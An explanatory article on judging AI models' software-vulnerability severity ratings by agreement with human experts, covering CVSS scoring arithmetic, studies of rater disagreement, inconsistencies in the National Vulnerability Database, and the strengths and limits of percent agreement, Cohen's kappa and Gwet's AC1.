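# Using Expert Agreement to Grade AI Security Judgments

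## What does it mean to grade a model's security judgment against an expert's?

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make a program do something its owners never meant to allow, such as hand over another user's files or run the attacker's code. Few organizations can fix every vulnerability immediately, so someone rates how severe each one is and the worst are fixed first. AI models now do some of this rating. To find out whether a model does it well, developers and researchers often count how many of its ratings match those of human professionals.

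Claude Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, found a flaw in the storage software MinIO and rated it critical, the top level. An outside security firm rated it high, one level down. MinIO's maintainers, who decide what to fix and publish, then settled on medium. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human*, they chose medium because an attacker would already need a root token, a credential with full administrative rights over the storage cluster, and would gain only read access.

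Without the maintainers' answer, an evaluator would have only the model's "critical" rating and the professional firm's "high" rating. The model may have exaggerated, the firm may have missed something, or the two may have pictured different installations of MinIO. The difference may also be no larger than professionals often have with each other. The maintainers' answer suggests that both ratings were too severe, although maintainers have some interest in a mild rating for their own product.

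### Who rates a flaw

A report of a new flaw first goes through triage, where someone checks whether the flaw is real and how urgent it is. A flaw that passes may get a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, a public label for one known software vulnerability. It also gets a severity level of none, low, medium, high or critical. Several parties may assign that level, and they do not all have the same information.

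The first judgment usually comes from the finder, which may be a researcher or, as with MinIO, a model. The finder has the code and a possible attack, but may have little information about how customers install the product. The vendor or maintainer knows more about that. FIRST, the non-profit that owns the main scoring standard, says that published scores usually come from the organization that maintains the product or from a third party scoring on its behalf.

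The organizations that maintain vulnerability records also assess flaws. A CVE Numbering Authority, which is authorized to issue CVEs, can attach a score when it registers a flaw. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the standards institute NIST, for years aimed to add its own score to every CVE, and researchers often use those scores as the correct answers. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, also adds assessments to CVE records.

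A finder that wants an independent check can bring in an outside security firm. Anthropic (2026) describes on its public disclosure dashboard how six such firms triage what its models find. The firms reproduce each issue, decide whether it is a real bug, rate its severity and write the report for the maintainer. The dashboard can therefore show three severity ratings for one finding, from Claude, the firm and the maintainer.

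FIRST intends scoring to be "agnostic to the individual and their organization". If two parties using the same version of its standard assign different levels to the same flaw, at least one of them has made a mistake or lacked a fact.

### How CVSS produces a score

The standard for rating a vulnerability's severity is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which turns a set of metric choices into a score from 0 to 10. Much of the research on human and model scoring uses version 3.1, which dates from 2019. The core of CVSS is the base score, which describes the flaw itself and assumes a reasonable worst case across the environments where the software runs. Optional temporal and environmental metrics adjust that score for factors such as available exploit code or a company's defenses, but most publishers give only the base score.

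A rater makes eight choices. Each choice except scope has a numerical weight.

| Metric | What the rater decides | Values and weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | How remote the attacker can be | Network 0.85, adjacent 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.20 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Whether the attack works at will or depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
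| Privileges required (PR) | What access the attacker must have beforehand | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 (low 0.68 and high 0.50 if scope changes) |
| User interaction (UI) | Whether another person has to do something | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Scope (S) | Whether the damage crosses a security boundary into other components | Unchanged or changed (selects the formula) |
| Confidentiality (C) | How much secret information leaks | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |
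| Integrity (I) | How far the attacker can alter data | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |
| Availability (A) | How far the attacker can shut the component down | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

The choices, written in shorthand, form the CVSS vector. The score follows from it in four steps:

1. Combine the three losses: ISS = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A). ISS stands for impact sub-score.
2. Compute impact. With scope unchanged, Impact = 6.42 × ISS. With scope changed, Impact = 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)^15.
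3. Compute ease of attack: Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI.
4. If Impact is zero or less, the score is 0. Otherwise add Impact and Exploitability, multiply the sum by 1.08 if scope changed, cap the result at 10 and round up to one decimal place.

Because the first step uses multiplication, each further loss adds less to the ISS than the one before. One high loss gives an ISS of 0.56, and three give about 0.91.

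A score of 0.0 is rated none, 0.1 to 3.9 low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 to 10.0 critical.

A vector that begins AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N describes a flaw that anyone on the internet can exploit at will, without an account or a victim's help. If it ends S:U/C:H/I:H/A:H, the damage is total but stays within the affected component.

- ISS = 1 − 0.44 × 0.44 × 0.44 = 0.915
- Impact = 6.42 × 0.915 = 5.87
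- Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89
- The sum is 9.76, which rounds up to **9.8, critical**.

Changing one choice, user interaction, from "none" to "required" lowers the last factor in Exploitability from 0.85 to 0.62. Exploitability falls to 2.84, and the sum is 8.71, which rounds up to **8.8, high**, even though the damage is the same. If a flaw is in code that renders web pages, one rater may picture a server that previews links automatically while another pictures a person who has to click, and that difference alone puts their ratings a full severity level apart. *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022) lists both vectors among the four most common.

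Raters can also disagree about a vulnerability and still give it the same score. If the 9.8 vector keeps user interaction at "none" but has privileges required set to "low", the score is again 8.8, because the weights 0.85 and 0.62 swap places in the multiplication. A rater who thinks the attacker needs an account therefore gives the same score as one who thinks the attacker must trick a victim.

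This arithmetic helps explain the MinIO ratings. Setting privileges required to "high", to account for the root token, lowers the score from 9.8 (critical) to 7.2 (high). Also setting integrity and availability to "none", because the attacker can only read, lowers it to 4.9 (medium). The three parties may have reasoned differently, but these two facts about the attack are enough to move a rating from critical to medium.

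Weights like 0.62 come mostly from expert opinion. Mell and colleagues recount that members of the CVSS working group took a set of real vulnerabilities, wrote a vector for each and labeled it with a severity. Contractors then fitted an equation to put the vectors into roughly the right severity bands. The experts labeled only a small number of the 2,592 possible vectors, so the equation fills in the rest. Even a correct CVSS 3.1 score is in this sense an extrapolation from a committee's judgments in 2014 and 2015.

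FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) keeps version 3.1's severity bands but changes the metrics and the way scores are calculated. User interaction is now rated as none, passive (for example, the victim views a doctored page) or active (for example, the victim dismisses a warning). A new metric, attack requirements, covers conditions such as a race that the attacker must win. Instead of rating scope, raters judge the impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability twice, once for the vulnerable system and once for any systems beyond it. A lookup table replaces the old equation. It is based on experts' ranking of vectors from 270 groups, with smaller adjustments inside each group. New labels show which metrics a score uses, from CVSS-B for base metrics alone to CVSS-BTE for base, threat and environmental metrics together. An evaluator who compares a model's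 3.1 score with an expert's 4.0 score is therefore comparing the results of two different procedures.

### Three claims behind one agreement figure

In 2026, Anthropic reported 89% agreement for Claude's severity ratings. Readers can take a figure like this as evidence for at least three claims, but it supports some better than others.

An agreement figure most directly addresses the claim that the model resembles professionals, once a statistic such as Cohen's kappa has corrected for chance matches. That resemblance may be all a company needs if it wants its reports queued in the order its own analysts would choose. But the result depends on which professionals the evaluator picks. On the MinIO flaw, the model's rating was one level away from the outside firm's and two levels away from the maintainers'.

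**The model applies the scoring rules correctly.** To check this, the evaluator needs the vector and the facts of the flaw. If the attacker must already hold administrative rights, then "privileges required: none" is wrong under the specification, however many raters choose it. Agreement on the final level is weak evidence, because two people can reach 8.8 from contradictory vectors. A rating of "critical" with no vector is even harder to check. Grading by agreement also penalizes a model for reading the rules more carefully than its graders do.

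A model could reproduce every CVSS base score and still be a poor guide to which flaw will hurt someone next month, because base scores aren't meant to measure how dangerous a flaw is in practice. They leave out whether anyone has written an exploit and whether a given company's copy of the software is reachable from the internet. FIRST places the number of affected customers, the money a breach would cost and any threat to life outside CVSS altogether.

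If a model's scores resemble those of professionals, an evaluator can conclude that the model scored correctly only by assuming that the professionals did. To draw conclusions about danger, the evaluator must also assume that correct scores track real harm. The agreement figure provides no evidence for either assumption.

### Reliability, validity and reference labels

Reliability is how closely repeated or independent ratings of the same case agree. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* by asking 59 CVSS users to rate the same flaws again after nine months, and 68% gave different severity ratings.

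A rating is valid to the extent that it reflects what it is meant to measure, so anyone testing validity has to specify what that is. Mell and colleagues tested whether the CVSS equation reflects the opinion of the experts who maintain it. Twelve of those experts compared 66 vectors that together cover 90% of the vulnerabilities in the NVD. The official scores were on average 0.13 points, and at most 0.40 points, from the nearest set of scores fully consistent with the experts' combined judgments. The equation therefore did well as a measure of expert opinion, but the study did not test it as a measure of harm, because it did not compare scores with attacks or losses.

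Ratings can be reliable without being valid. If every rater overlooks the root token, every rater gives MinIO's flaw the same inflated score.

A reference label is the human judgment an evaluator compares a model's answer to, whether or not that judgment is correct. In *From Description to Score*, Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2026) graded six language models on more than 31,000 CVEs and treated the published metric values as "ground truth", while acknowledging that those values may vary somewhat. This is a practical choice for a large study, and perhaps the only feasible one, but the word "truth" can mislead because the published values are human judgments that may be wrong.

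In July 2026 an unknown party published a batch of vulnerability reports, many of them about the database software SQLite. The NVD quickly marked the SQLite flaws critical, and CISA agreed. Researchers at the security company JFrog found that the code cited in the reports either did not exist in those versions of SQLite or had nothing to do with the supposed bug, and that the sample attacks did not cause any crashes (Berger, 2026, *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes*). JFrog judged 54 of 55 CVEs from the same source to be AI inventions (Constantin, 2026, *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*). MITRE, which manages the CVE program, then seems to have withdrawn the entire batch (Coopersmith, 2026, *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S*).

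While those labels were in place, a model would have gained a point for answering "critical" and lost one for answering "this bug does not exist." Grading against a second official opinion would not have changed these scores, because it matched the first.

### Why evaluators use expert agreement anyway

The most obvious reason to grade against an expert's judgment is that a new flaw has no established correct answer. Attackers may not have used it yet, or may have done so unnoticed, and often there is no patch. Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable sign of impact than the number of findings its reviewers confirm, but warns that patches take a long time to arrive. By 2 November 2026, it had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities and knew of patches for 629, about one in eight. If an evaluator waited for the rest, the developer might replace the model in the meantime. Even a patch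 mostly shows that the maintainer thought the bug worth fixing, and is weak evidence of whether it deserved a "high" or "critical" rating.

Opinions are also quick and inexpensive to collect. The CVSS users whom Wunder and colleagues surveyed take about five minutes per assessment. Demonstrating an attack can take much more time and money. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic spent nearly $2,000 on computing to turn one known flaw in the Linux kernel into a working exploit, which took up to a day of running time. Published scores save even the effort of collecting opinions, so Jafarikhah and colleagues could grade their six models without commissioning new ratings.

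A careful opinion takes more than five minutes, because the expert has to reproduce the flaw before rating it. Anthropic says human triage limits how fast it can disclose findings. Its outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of 37,966 candidate findings by early November, roughly a sixth. The maintainers who receive the reports are also short of time, and several have told Anthropic that they are severely constrained. So the most informed raters are also the hardest to get, and an evaluator in a hurry will tend to settle for someone who has only read the description.

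Abdullahi (2026) reports that CVE disclosures passed 100,000 in 2026. NIST (2026) says that submissions to the NVD rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and that its staff could not keep up even though they added details to a record of nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025. Since 15 April 2026, the NVD no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the authority that submitted the CVE has already given one. For many newer flaws, the only public reference label may therefore be a single score from that authority, which can be the vendor itself.

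## How often do security professionals agree on the severity of the same vulnerability?

In studies that compare overall severity levels, two ratings of the same flaw match roughly six times out of ten. Agreement varies more across the individual CVSS choices, and on some of them two professionals picked at random would agree about half the time. Most of this evidence comes from people who worked alone from a short description, and teams that can inspect the software may agree more often.

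### How 196 CVSS users split

Wunder and colleagues ran the most detailed test, in which 196 participants each rated four of eight real vulnerabilities under CVSS version 3.1. All of them were using CVSS to rate vulnerabilities at the time and had done so for 6.5 years on average. About half described themselves as advanced or expert.

Two of the flaws allowed cross-site scripting (XSS) in Open edX, software for running online courses. In XSS, an attacker's code runs in the browser of someone visiting a legitimate site. Reflected XSS requires the victim to click a link the attacker prepared, while in stored XSS the code is already on a page and runs for everyone who opens it. The survey also included a database attack on Cisco management software, memory errors in Adobe Acrobat and Google Chrome triggered by a malicious PDF, and Android banking apps that did not check whether they had reached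 the real server.

Before the survey, the researchers asked experienced raters which metrics cause arguments, then studied three of them: attack vector, user interaction and scope. The table gives the approximate splits in participants' answers. The last column is the chance that two randomly chosen participants gave the same answer. For a 70/30 split, that chance is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58.

| Flaw | Metric | How participants split | Answer under FIRST's guidance | Chance that two match |
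|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Attack vector | 70% network, 30% local | Network | 58% |
| Acrobat | Attack vector | 60% local, 40% network | Local | 52% |
| Banking apps | Attack vector | 60% network, nearly 30% adjacent | Network | 46% |
| Reflected XSS | User interaction | 76% required, 24% none | Required | 64% |
| Stored XSS | User interaction | 58% required, 42% none | Required | 51% |
| Both XSS flaws | Scope | 60% unchanged, 40% changed | Changed | 52% |
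| Cisco, Acrobat, Chrome | Scope | 60% unchanged, 40% changed | Unchanged | 52% |

About 60% of participants chose "unchanged" for scope on every flaw, whether or not that was correct. One participant wrote of scope, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses." For the XSS flaws, "unchanged" was wrong under the rules, so a majority vote among these professionals would have given the wrong answer.

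A disagreement about one metric changes the severity level of some flaws but not others. The published vector for the Cisco flaw gives a score of 7.2, which is high, and changing only the scope raises it to 9.1, which is critical. Changing the attack vector for the Acrobat flaw from local to network raises the score from 7.8 to 8.8, but both are high. Stored XSS goes from 5.4 to 6.4 if the rater decides that the victim doesn't have to do anything, but both are medium. Someone who compared only the severity levels would miss the Acrobat and XSS disagreements.

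The researchers looked for cases likely to cause disagreement, so these splits don't describe CVSS ratings in general. The flaws were common ones, though, and the survey covers the top three types on MITRE's 2022 list of the most dangerous software weaknesses. The survey leaves out the impact metrics (confidentiality, integrity and availability), which depend most on knowing the product. Agreement on these could well be worse, since participants commented 67 times that missing context made them hard to rate, compared with 20 such comments for attack vector, user interaction and scope together.

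The last two items were weaknesses that help an attacker but don't permit an attack on their own. One was a Cisco page that reveals its server version, and the other was a Synology router that omits a protective setting from a cookie. Under FIRST's rules, a flaw that does no damage scores zero, or "none", but only 9.2% of participants gave the Cisco page that rating, and 7.1% gave it to the router. One participant had already decided the severity should be low, and admitted to arbitrarily picking "physical" as the attack vector to get that score.

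Published scores may be more consistent than these individual answers. Participants said about ten people usually take part in an assessment at their workplace, and 55% said colleagues always or often review their base scores.

### The same person, nine months later

In the follow-up, the 59 returning participants rated two of their original flaws again, mixed in with two that were new to them. The main survey had measured consistency between people, while the follow-up measured each person's consistency with themselves. If one rater always counts opening a web page as user interaction and a colleague never does, they will always disagree on stored XSS, even though each is consistent. Such fixed habits don't affect the comparison when the same person rates a flaw twice, so any difference comes from a change in that person's judgment.

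| Flaw | Same severity level | Lower the second time | Higher the second time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored XSS | 19 | 5 | 8 |
| Cisco page revealing server version | 21 | 5 | 6 |
| Acrobat | 15 | 6 | 6 |
| Router cookie setting | 12 | 8 | 7 |

Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) fell in a different severity level. The 68% that Wunder and colleagues report is a share of people, apparently those who changed at least one of their two ratings. A 43% chance of changing each rating would produce about the same share (1 − 0.57² ≈ 0.68).

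The changes were split almost evenly, with 27 up and 24 down. Much of the movement looks like noise, since participants who had learned something about these flaws in the meantime would probably have shifted mostly in one direction. Ratings may change less often for an average flaw, because the researchers chose stored XSS and Acrobat for the follow-up after those had drawn less consistent answers than similar flaws. Still, a single rating from one expert partly reflects how that expert happened to read the flaw that day.

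### Students, professionals and an answer key

*Measuring the accuracy of software vulnerability assessments* (Allodi, Cremonini and colleagues, 2020) compared three groups' scores with an answer key, because disagreement alone doesn't show who is wrong. The groups were 35 computer science master's students with no security training, 19 master's students in security, and 19 security professionals with a median of six years' experience. All of them attended the same introductory seminar and then had 90 minutes to score 30 vulnerabilities from their public descriptions. Nobody had scored with CVSS version 3 before, so even the professionals were new to this task.

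An earlier version of the study, *The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments* (2018), gives errors for each metric. Attack complexity and user interaction have only two possible values, so their figures are error rates. The other figures are the average number of steps between a participant's answer and the answer key. Answering "high" instead of "none" counts as two steps.

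| Metric | Untrained students | Security students | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack complexity | 47% wrong | 35% wrong | 35% wrong |
| User interaction | 45% wrong | 45% wrong | 28% wrong |
| Attack vector | 0.67 steps | 0.56 steps | 0.54 steps |
| Privileges required | 0.60 steps | 0.55 steps | 0.54 steps |
| Confidentiality | 0.72 steps | 0.48 steps | 0.48 steps |
| Integrity | 0.68 steps | 0.47 steps | 0.45 steps |
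| Availability | 0.82 steps | 0.51 steps | 0.51 steps |

On the two-valued metrics, the untrained students did little better than chance. Security knowledge helped, whether it came from a degree or a job. The professionals clearly beat the security students only on user interaction, perhaps because they had seen on the job how attacks such as phishing reach people. They still got more than a quarter of the user interaction answers wrong.

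Errors on single metrics do not always change the severity level. For one of the 30 flaws, in the Windows fax cover page editor, the study shows one randomly chosen answer from each group. The answer key's vector gives a score of 7.8 if scope is unchanged. The security student wrongly thought the attacker needs an account, which gives 7.3. The professional wrongly thought the victim doesn't have to do anything, which gives 8.4. All three scores are rated high. The untrained student was confident but got all seven metrics wrong, which would have given 5.0, a medium score. Allodi and colleagues found that participants' overall scores were only marginally off from the key, despite many errors on individual metrics.

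"Correct" in this experiment meant identical to the rating from FIRST's CVSS Special Interest Group, the experts who maintain the standard. Because the group decides what the rules mean, a different rating is fairly good evidence that someone misapplied the rules, but weaker evidence that they misjudged the danger. The group's members also rate from short descriptions, and such ratings usually take two to five minutes each, so the answer key comes from much the same kind of quick reading that it was used to grade. Allodi and colleagues concede that other security experts have criticized some of the group's ratings, but ask how anyone could show that a different rating was better. They left out the scope metric because the group's own members disagreed on how to handle it.

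The two studies differ on whether experience reduces errors. Among the 13 professionals who described their background to Allodi and colleagues, each extra year in security was associated with 14% lower odds of an error on user interaction and 20% lower odds on privileges required. Wunder and colleagues, with a far larger sample, found no link between years of using CVSS and correct answers. Their participants did better if they consulted the CVSS documents while rating, or if they could answer seven questions about the finer points of the rules, but all the personal factors together explained only about 12% of the variation. The larger survey deserves more weight here, although it measured years of using CVSS rather than years in security.

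### Ranking severity when the facts are fixed

People can also disagree about severity even when they agree on every fact. In *The Generation of Software Security Scoring Systems Leveraging Human Expert Opinion* (Mell, 2021), three researchers compared pairs of CVSS vectors and chose the more severe one in each pair. The vectors already specified whether an attack needs a click or an account, so the researchers did not have to work that out. Each researcher ranked the 65 most common vectors in three separate sessions.

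Mell reports that 14.96% of the relations were inconsistent between two people, and 10.58% between two sessions by the same person. The true rates may be twice as high, because the published percentage for two people fits a total of 4,160 pairs, but 65 vectors form only 2,080. The average of 622 inconsistent pairs between people is 30% of 2,080. In 389 of the 622, the two people disagreed about which vector was worse. In the rest, only one person called the two vectors equal.

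None of the three, including Mell, was an experienced vulnerability analyst, and the experiment was a demonstration of a method for building scoring systems, so its results don't show how much professionals differ. They do illustrate a disagreement that never appears in CVSS scores, because two raters who choose the same vector get the same score even if they disagree about how severe the flaw is.

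### Scores in the National Vulnerability Database

Many evaluators take their reference labels from the NVD instead of an expert panel. Wunder and colleagues summarize a 2015 study in which Holm and Afridi surveyed 384 people using CVSS version 2. In that study, 38% of the ratings fell in a different severity level from the NVD's, but the comparison doesn't show which ratings were right.

The NVD's scores are also sometimes inconsistent with each other. In *The Flaw Within*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2023) looked for entries with similar descriptions but different scores. They used a language model to group 124,034 descriptions by meaning, separated the groups by type of flaw, and then required a match on key details such as the access an attacker needs. About one in ten entries (12,866) were in groups with more than one score. The method was 79% accurate on a sample they sorted by hand,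 so some of these groups probably mix flaws that really differ. In a stricter comparison, they grouped only entries with word-for-word identical descriptions, and 528 of the 2,234 groups (24%) contained different scores.

The privileges required metric differed most often, in about half of the inconsistent groups with similar descriptions. Scope seldom differed, although the surveyed CVSS users disagreed widely about it. The NVD's analysts may share a habit for rating scope that people outside the NVD do not follow. Such a rater convention makes scores consistent whether or not it is correct.

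Some of the inconsistencies are not rating errors. Three 2017 entries for HPE Data Protector share one description but have scores of 9.8, 7.5 and 5.5. Zhang and colleagues read the technical write-ups and found three different flaws, each with a score that fitted it. The first let a remote attacker take over the machine, the second let one shut the service down, and the third required local access. Someone had apparently pasted the first description into the other two entries. A group of Cisco entries looks more like carelessness by raters. According to their descriptions, the attacker must persuade a user to click a link, yet two of the entries have user interaction set to "none".

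Comparisons with the NVD will be harder to make for newer flaws. NIST dropped most second scores in April 2026, though anyone can still request one by email. It also now adds details only to the CVEs it considers most likely to have widespread impact. It lists the others as "lowest priority" and does not schedule them for analysis, so a low-priority flaw whose issuer gave no score may have no score at all. NIST has also moved its backlog of unanalyzed entries from before 1 March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category.

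NIST regards the second score as duplicated effort, which is understandable given its workload, but that score gave anyone measuring agreement a second opinion on the same flaw. Future labels may be partly automated. NIST says it is developing automated systems for the database, and in August it asked the public how to modernize the NVD for AI-powered vulnerability research, as Poireault (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*. If software starts to propose the scores, evaluators comparing a model with human judgment will have to check which labels a human chose.

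### Why raters disagree, and what could be fixed

Some raters do not know the rules. Over 30% of the CVSS users that Wunder and colleagues surveyed had never consulted the documentation. When asked what the availability metric covers, 112 of 196 participants included the availability of data, although the official guide limits the metric to the performance and operation of the affected component. In FIRST's examples, opening an infected page counts as user interaction, yet 42% chose "none" for that metric when rating stored XSS. Training could plausibly remove much of this disagreement, but few participants had taken FIRST's own course (11 for version 3.1), so the survey is a poor test of whether that course works.

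Software prompts have had mixed results. *Tool-Assisted CVSS Vulnerability Scoring* (2026), a controlled study from VU Amsterdam, tested a tool that highlights relevant keywords in a vulnerability description. The 389 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, websites where people do small paid tasks, so they are not a sample of working security analysts. The tool did not consistently improve accuracy across levels of expertise, but it helped with some types of flaw, such as writing outside the memory reserved for a program's data, and with scoring attack complexity, privileges required and scope. Participants also improved on later tasks, so the tool may be more useful for training than for everyday scoring. It could also raise users' confidence, which is a drawback when their accuracy stays the same.

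Sometimes a careful reader of the rules would still be unsure which rating to give. The Acrobat and Chrome attacks both start with a malicious PDF, but FIRST's examples rate Acrobat's attack vector "local" and Chrome's "network". The explanation for Acrobat is that the flaw is in local document software. Yet the examples also recommend "network" if the victim could load the file either over a network or from local media. A separate user guide has another rule, for data that one component receives and passes to another. A course can teach raters the official answers to these two cases, but they will need a clearer rule to rate new cases like them.

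CVSS 4.0 has a separate value for passive user interaction, which should suit stored XSS. It also removes the scope metric, but that may resolve less disagreement, because raters still have to decide where one system ends and the next begins. The experiments described here used earlier versions of CVSS, so their figures for scope and user interaction don't apply to 4.0 or to Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), an alternative that uses a decision tree. SSVC avoids arguments about numerical weights, but two people can still answer the question at a branch differently.

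**Missing facts** are a problem that neither training nor clearer rules can solve. The HPE description said only that a remote code execution vulnerability "was found" in certain versions, not what access an attacker would need. A description can also mislead. One flaw that Allodi and colleagues used was in Java's software for writing image files, and its description mentioned "remote attackers". Many students got the attack vector wrong, probably because of that phrase. The correct answer was "local", since the program has to load the image on the victim's machine. Better descriptions would help in such cases, as would giving raters the code or a working attack.

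Even with the same description, raters may picture different installations. Some survey participants assumed that an attacker on the banking apps would have to be on the victim's local network, while others assumed the attacker could intercept traffic anywhere along the route. With the Java flaw, participants in all three of Allodi's groups often misjudged the damage. They seem to have read "gain privileges" as a moderate gain, but Java usually runs with high privileges, so the attacker would get full access. Raters can apply CVSS's reasonable-worst-case rule only if they know how people run the software. If raters wrote their assumptions next to the score, they might still disagree, but readers could see what they disagreed about.

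Carelessness is easier to fix. A colleague who reread the Cisco entries would probably have noticed that a victim had to click a link, and a simple program could flag the contradiction. It is hard to tell how much of the 43% change in repeated ratings comes from carelessness, because a careful rater who finds two answers equally defensible may also switch between them.

We can learn little about incentives from the surveys, because participants had nothing to gain from a higher or lower score, as vendors and customers sometimes do. Allodi and colleagues note that merchants who accept credit cards are supposed to have no vulnerabilities with a base score above 4. A vendor that sells to them has a reason to prefer 3.9 to 4.3, even if its analysts know the scoring rules perfectly. An outside rating is a better safeguard against biased scoring than more training.

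## Which statistics measure agreement, and what can each one hide?

No single statistic fully describes agreement on severity ratings. When one rating is very common, percent agreement can look high and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, can look low. None of the usual measures shows whether a model rates flaws too high or too low. It is safest to report the full table of the model's ratings against the expert's, with the statistics as a summary.

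### Counting matches

Percent agreement is the percentage of cases in which two raters give the same answer. It shows how often one rating could replace the other, but not how often the two would have matched if neither rater had looked at the case. *Measurement in Health and Disease*, a set of course notes from the University of York, gives an invented example with 100 cases. Observers A and B each answer "yes" 20 times, but both answer "yes" in only 10 cases. Observer C answers "no" every time. B and C each agree with A in 80 cases, although C's answers don't depend on the cases.

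Agreement within one level counts identical or adjacent ratings as a match. It shows how rare large errors are, but it is very lenient on a short scale. A model that rates every flaw "high" matches the expert on every flaw the expert rates medium, high or critical. The statistic also hides disagreements between high and critical, even if a company patches critical flaws overnight and leaves high ones for a month.

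Exact agreement and agreement within one class can differ widely for the same raters. *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977) analyzes the diagnoses of two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans. Each sorted the records of 149 Winnipeg patients into four classes: certain, probable, possible, and doubtful or no multiple sclerosis. They chose the same class for 64 patients, or 43%, and adjacent classes for another 64, so their agreement within one class was 86%.

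### Cohen's kappa

Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 to remove the agreement that two raters would reach even if their answers were unrelated:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed percent agreement, written as a fraction. Pe is the agreement expected by chance. It equals the share of cases in which the first rater gives an answer times the share in which the second rater gives that answer, added up over all possible answers. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the raters agree only as often as expected by chance, and a negative value means they agree less often than that. Observer C above has a kappa of 0, and Observer B has a kappa of about 0.37.

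Suppose a model and an expert mark each of 100 vulnerabilities as "urgent" or "not urgent", and do this for two different sets.

| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Both say urgent | 45 | 5 |
| Both say not urgent | 45 | 85 |
| Only the model says urgent | 5 | 5 |
| Only the expert says urgent | 5 | 5 |
| **Percent agreement** | **90%** | **90%** |
| **Cohen's kappa** | **0.80** | **0.44** |
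| **Gwet's AC1** | **0.80** | **0.88** |

In the first set, each rater calls half the flaws urgent. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80. In the second set, each rater calls 10 flaws urgent. Chance agreement rises to 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, and kappa falls to 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44, even though the number of disagreements is the same in both sets.

This is the prevalence problem, which arises because kappa depends on both the raters' accuracy and how common each answer is. The York notes give a formula for the kappa of two raters who are equally accurate on every type of case. If each is right 95% of the time, they agree in 90.5% of cases, whatever the mix of urgent and non-urgent flaws. Their kappa is 0.81 when half the flaws are urgent, 0.61 when a tenth are, and 0.25 when one in fifty is. An evaluator who tested the same model on all three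 mixes might wrongly conclude that it had become worse. For the same reason, Anthropic's 89% agreement for Claude's severity ratings could correspond to a wide range of kappas.

Kappa stops being informative when nearly all the scores are identical. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports one such item, on which two raters agreed for 13 of 14 AI models but had a kappa of 0.00. If both raters give every case the same answer, Pe is 1 and the formula divides by zero. *Whose Safety?* (2026) treats kappa as undefined for a set of papers that all had the same label by design.

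### Is kappa or AC1 misleading?

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed AC1 as a remedy. It has the same form as kappa but a different chance term. For two categories that term is

Pe = 2π(1 − π)

where π is the average share of cases that the two raters put in one of the categories. For more categories, as *High Agreement and High Prevalence* sets out, the evaluator computes π(1 − π) for each category, adds these up and divides by the number of categories minus one. In the second set above, Pe is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 and AC1 is 0.72 / 0.82 = 0.88. When both answers are equally common, kappa and AC1 coincide. As one answer becomes rarer and percent agreement stays the same, kappa falls and AC1 rises.

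Kappa and AC1 can also move in opposite directions in real data. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) compared four AI systems that checked company filings for a particular kind of debt term. A change in the rule for which documents counted made positive answers somewhat more common. Kappa then rose for all six pairs of systems and AC1 fell for all six, purely because of the chance terms. The shifts were small, at most 0.016, but whether agreement appeared to improve depended on which coefficient an evaluator used.

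In the chapter *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, Gwet objects to kappa because Cohen's chance term is a probability of agreement only if the two ratings are independent. Competent raters who look at the same flaw don't give independent ratings, so the term doesn't describe anything that happened while they were rating. AC1 is based on a different idea, which *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* calls "occasional guessing". It assumes that every rater gets the easy cases right and guesses at random on the hard ones, so it counts only matching guesses as chance agreement.

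AC1 also stays closer to what most people would call good agreement. Gwet co-authored *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, a 2013 study of clinicians diagnosing personality disorders. Four pairs of raters agreed on schizoid personality disorder in 88% to 100% of cases, but one pair had a kappa of only 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites simulations in which AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than several forms of kappa. This helps when samples are small and one answer is rare.

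Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, argue that AC1 rewards raters for favoring the same answer. Suppose two raters each answer "yes" in 90 of 100 cases. Each has only 10 "no" answers, so they can disagree in at most 20 cases and must agree in at least 80%. At that minimum, they never agree on a "no", and kappa is −0.11, but AC1 is still 0.76. Vach and Gerke also point out that AC1's chance-agreement term, 2π(1 − π), is the probability that two raters *disagree* if they answer independently and each says "yes" at rate π, which is an odd thing to subtract from an agreement rate.

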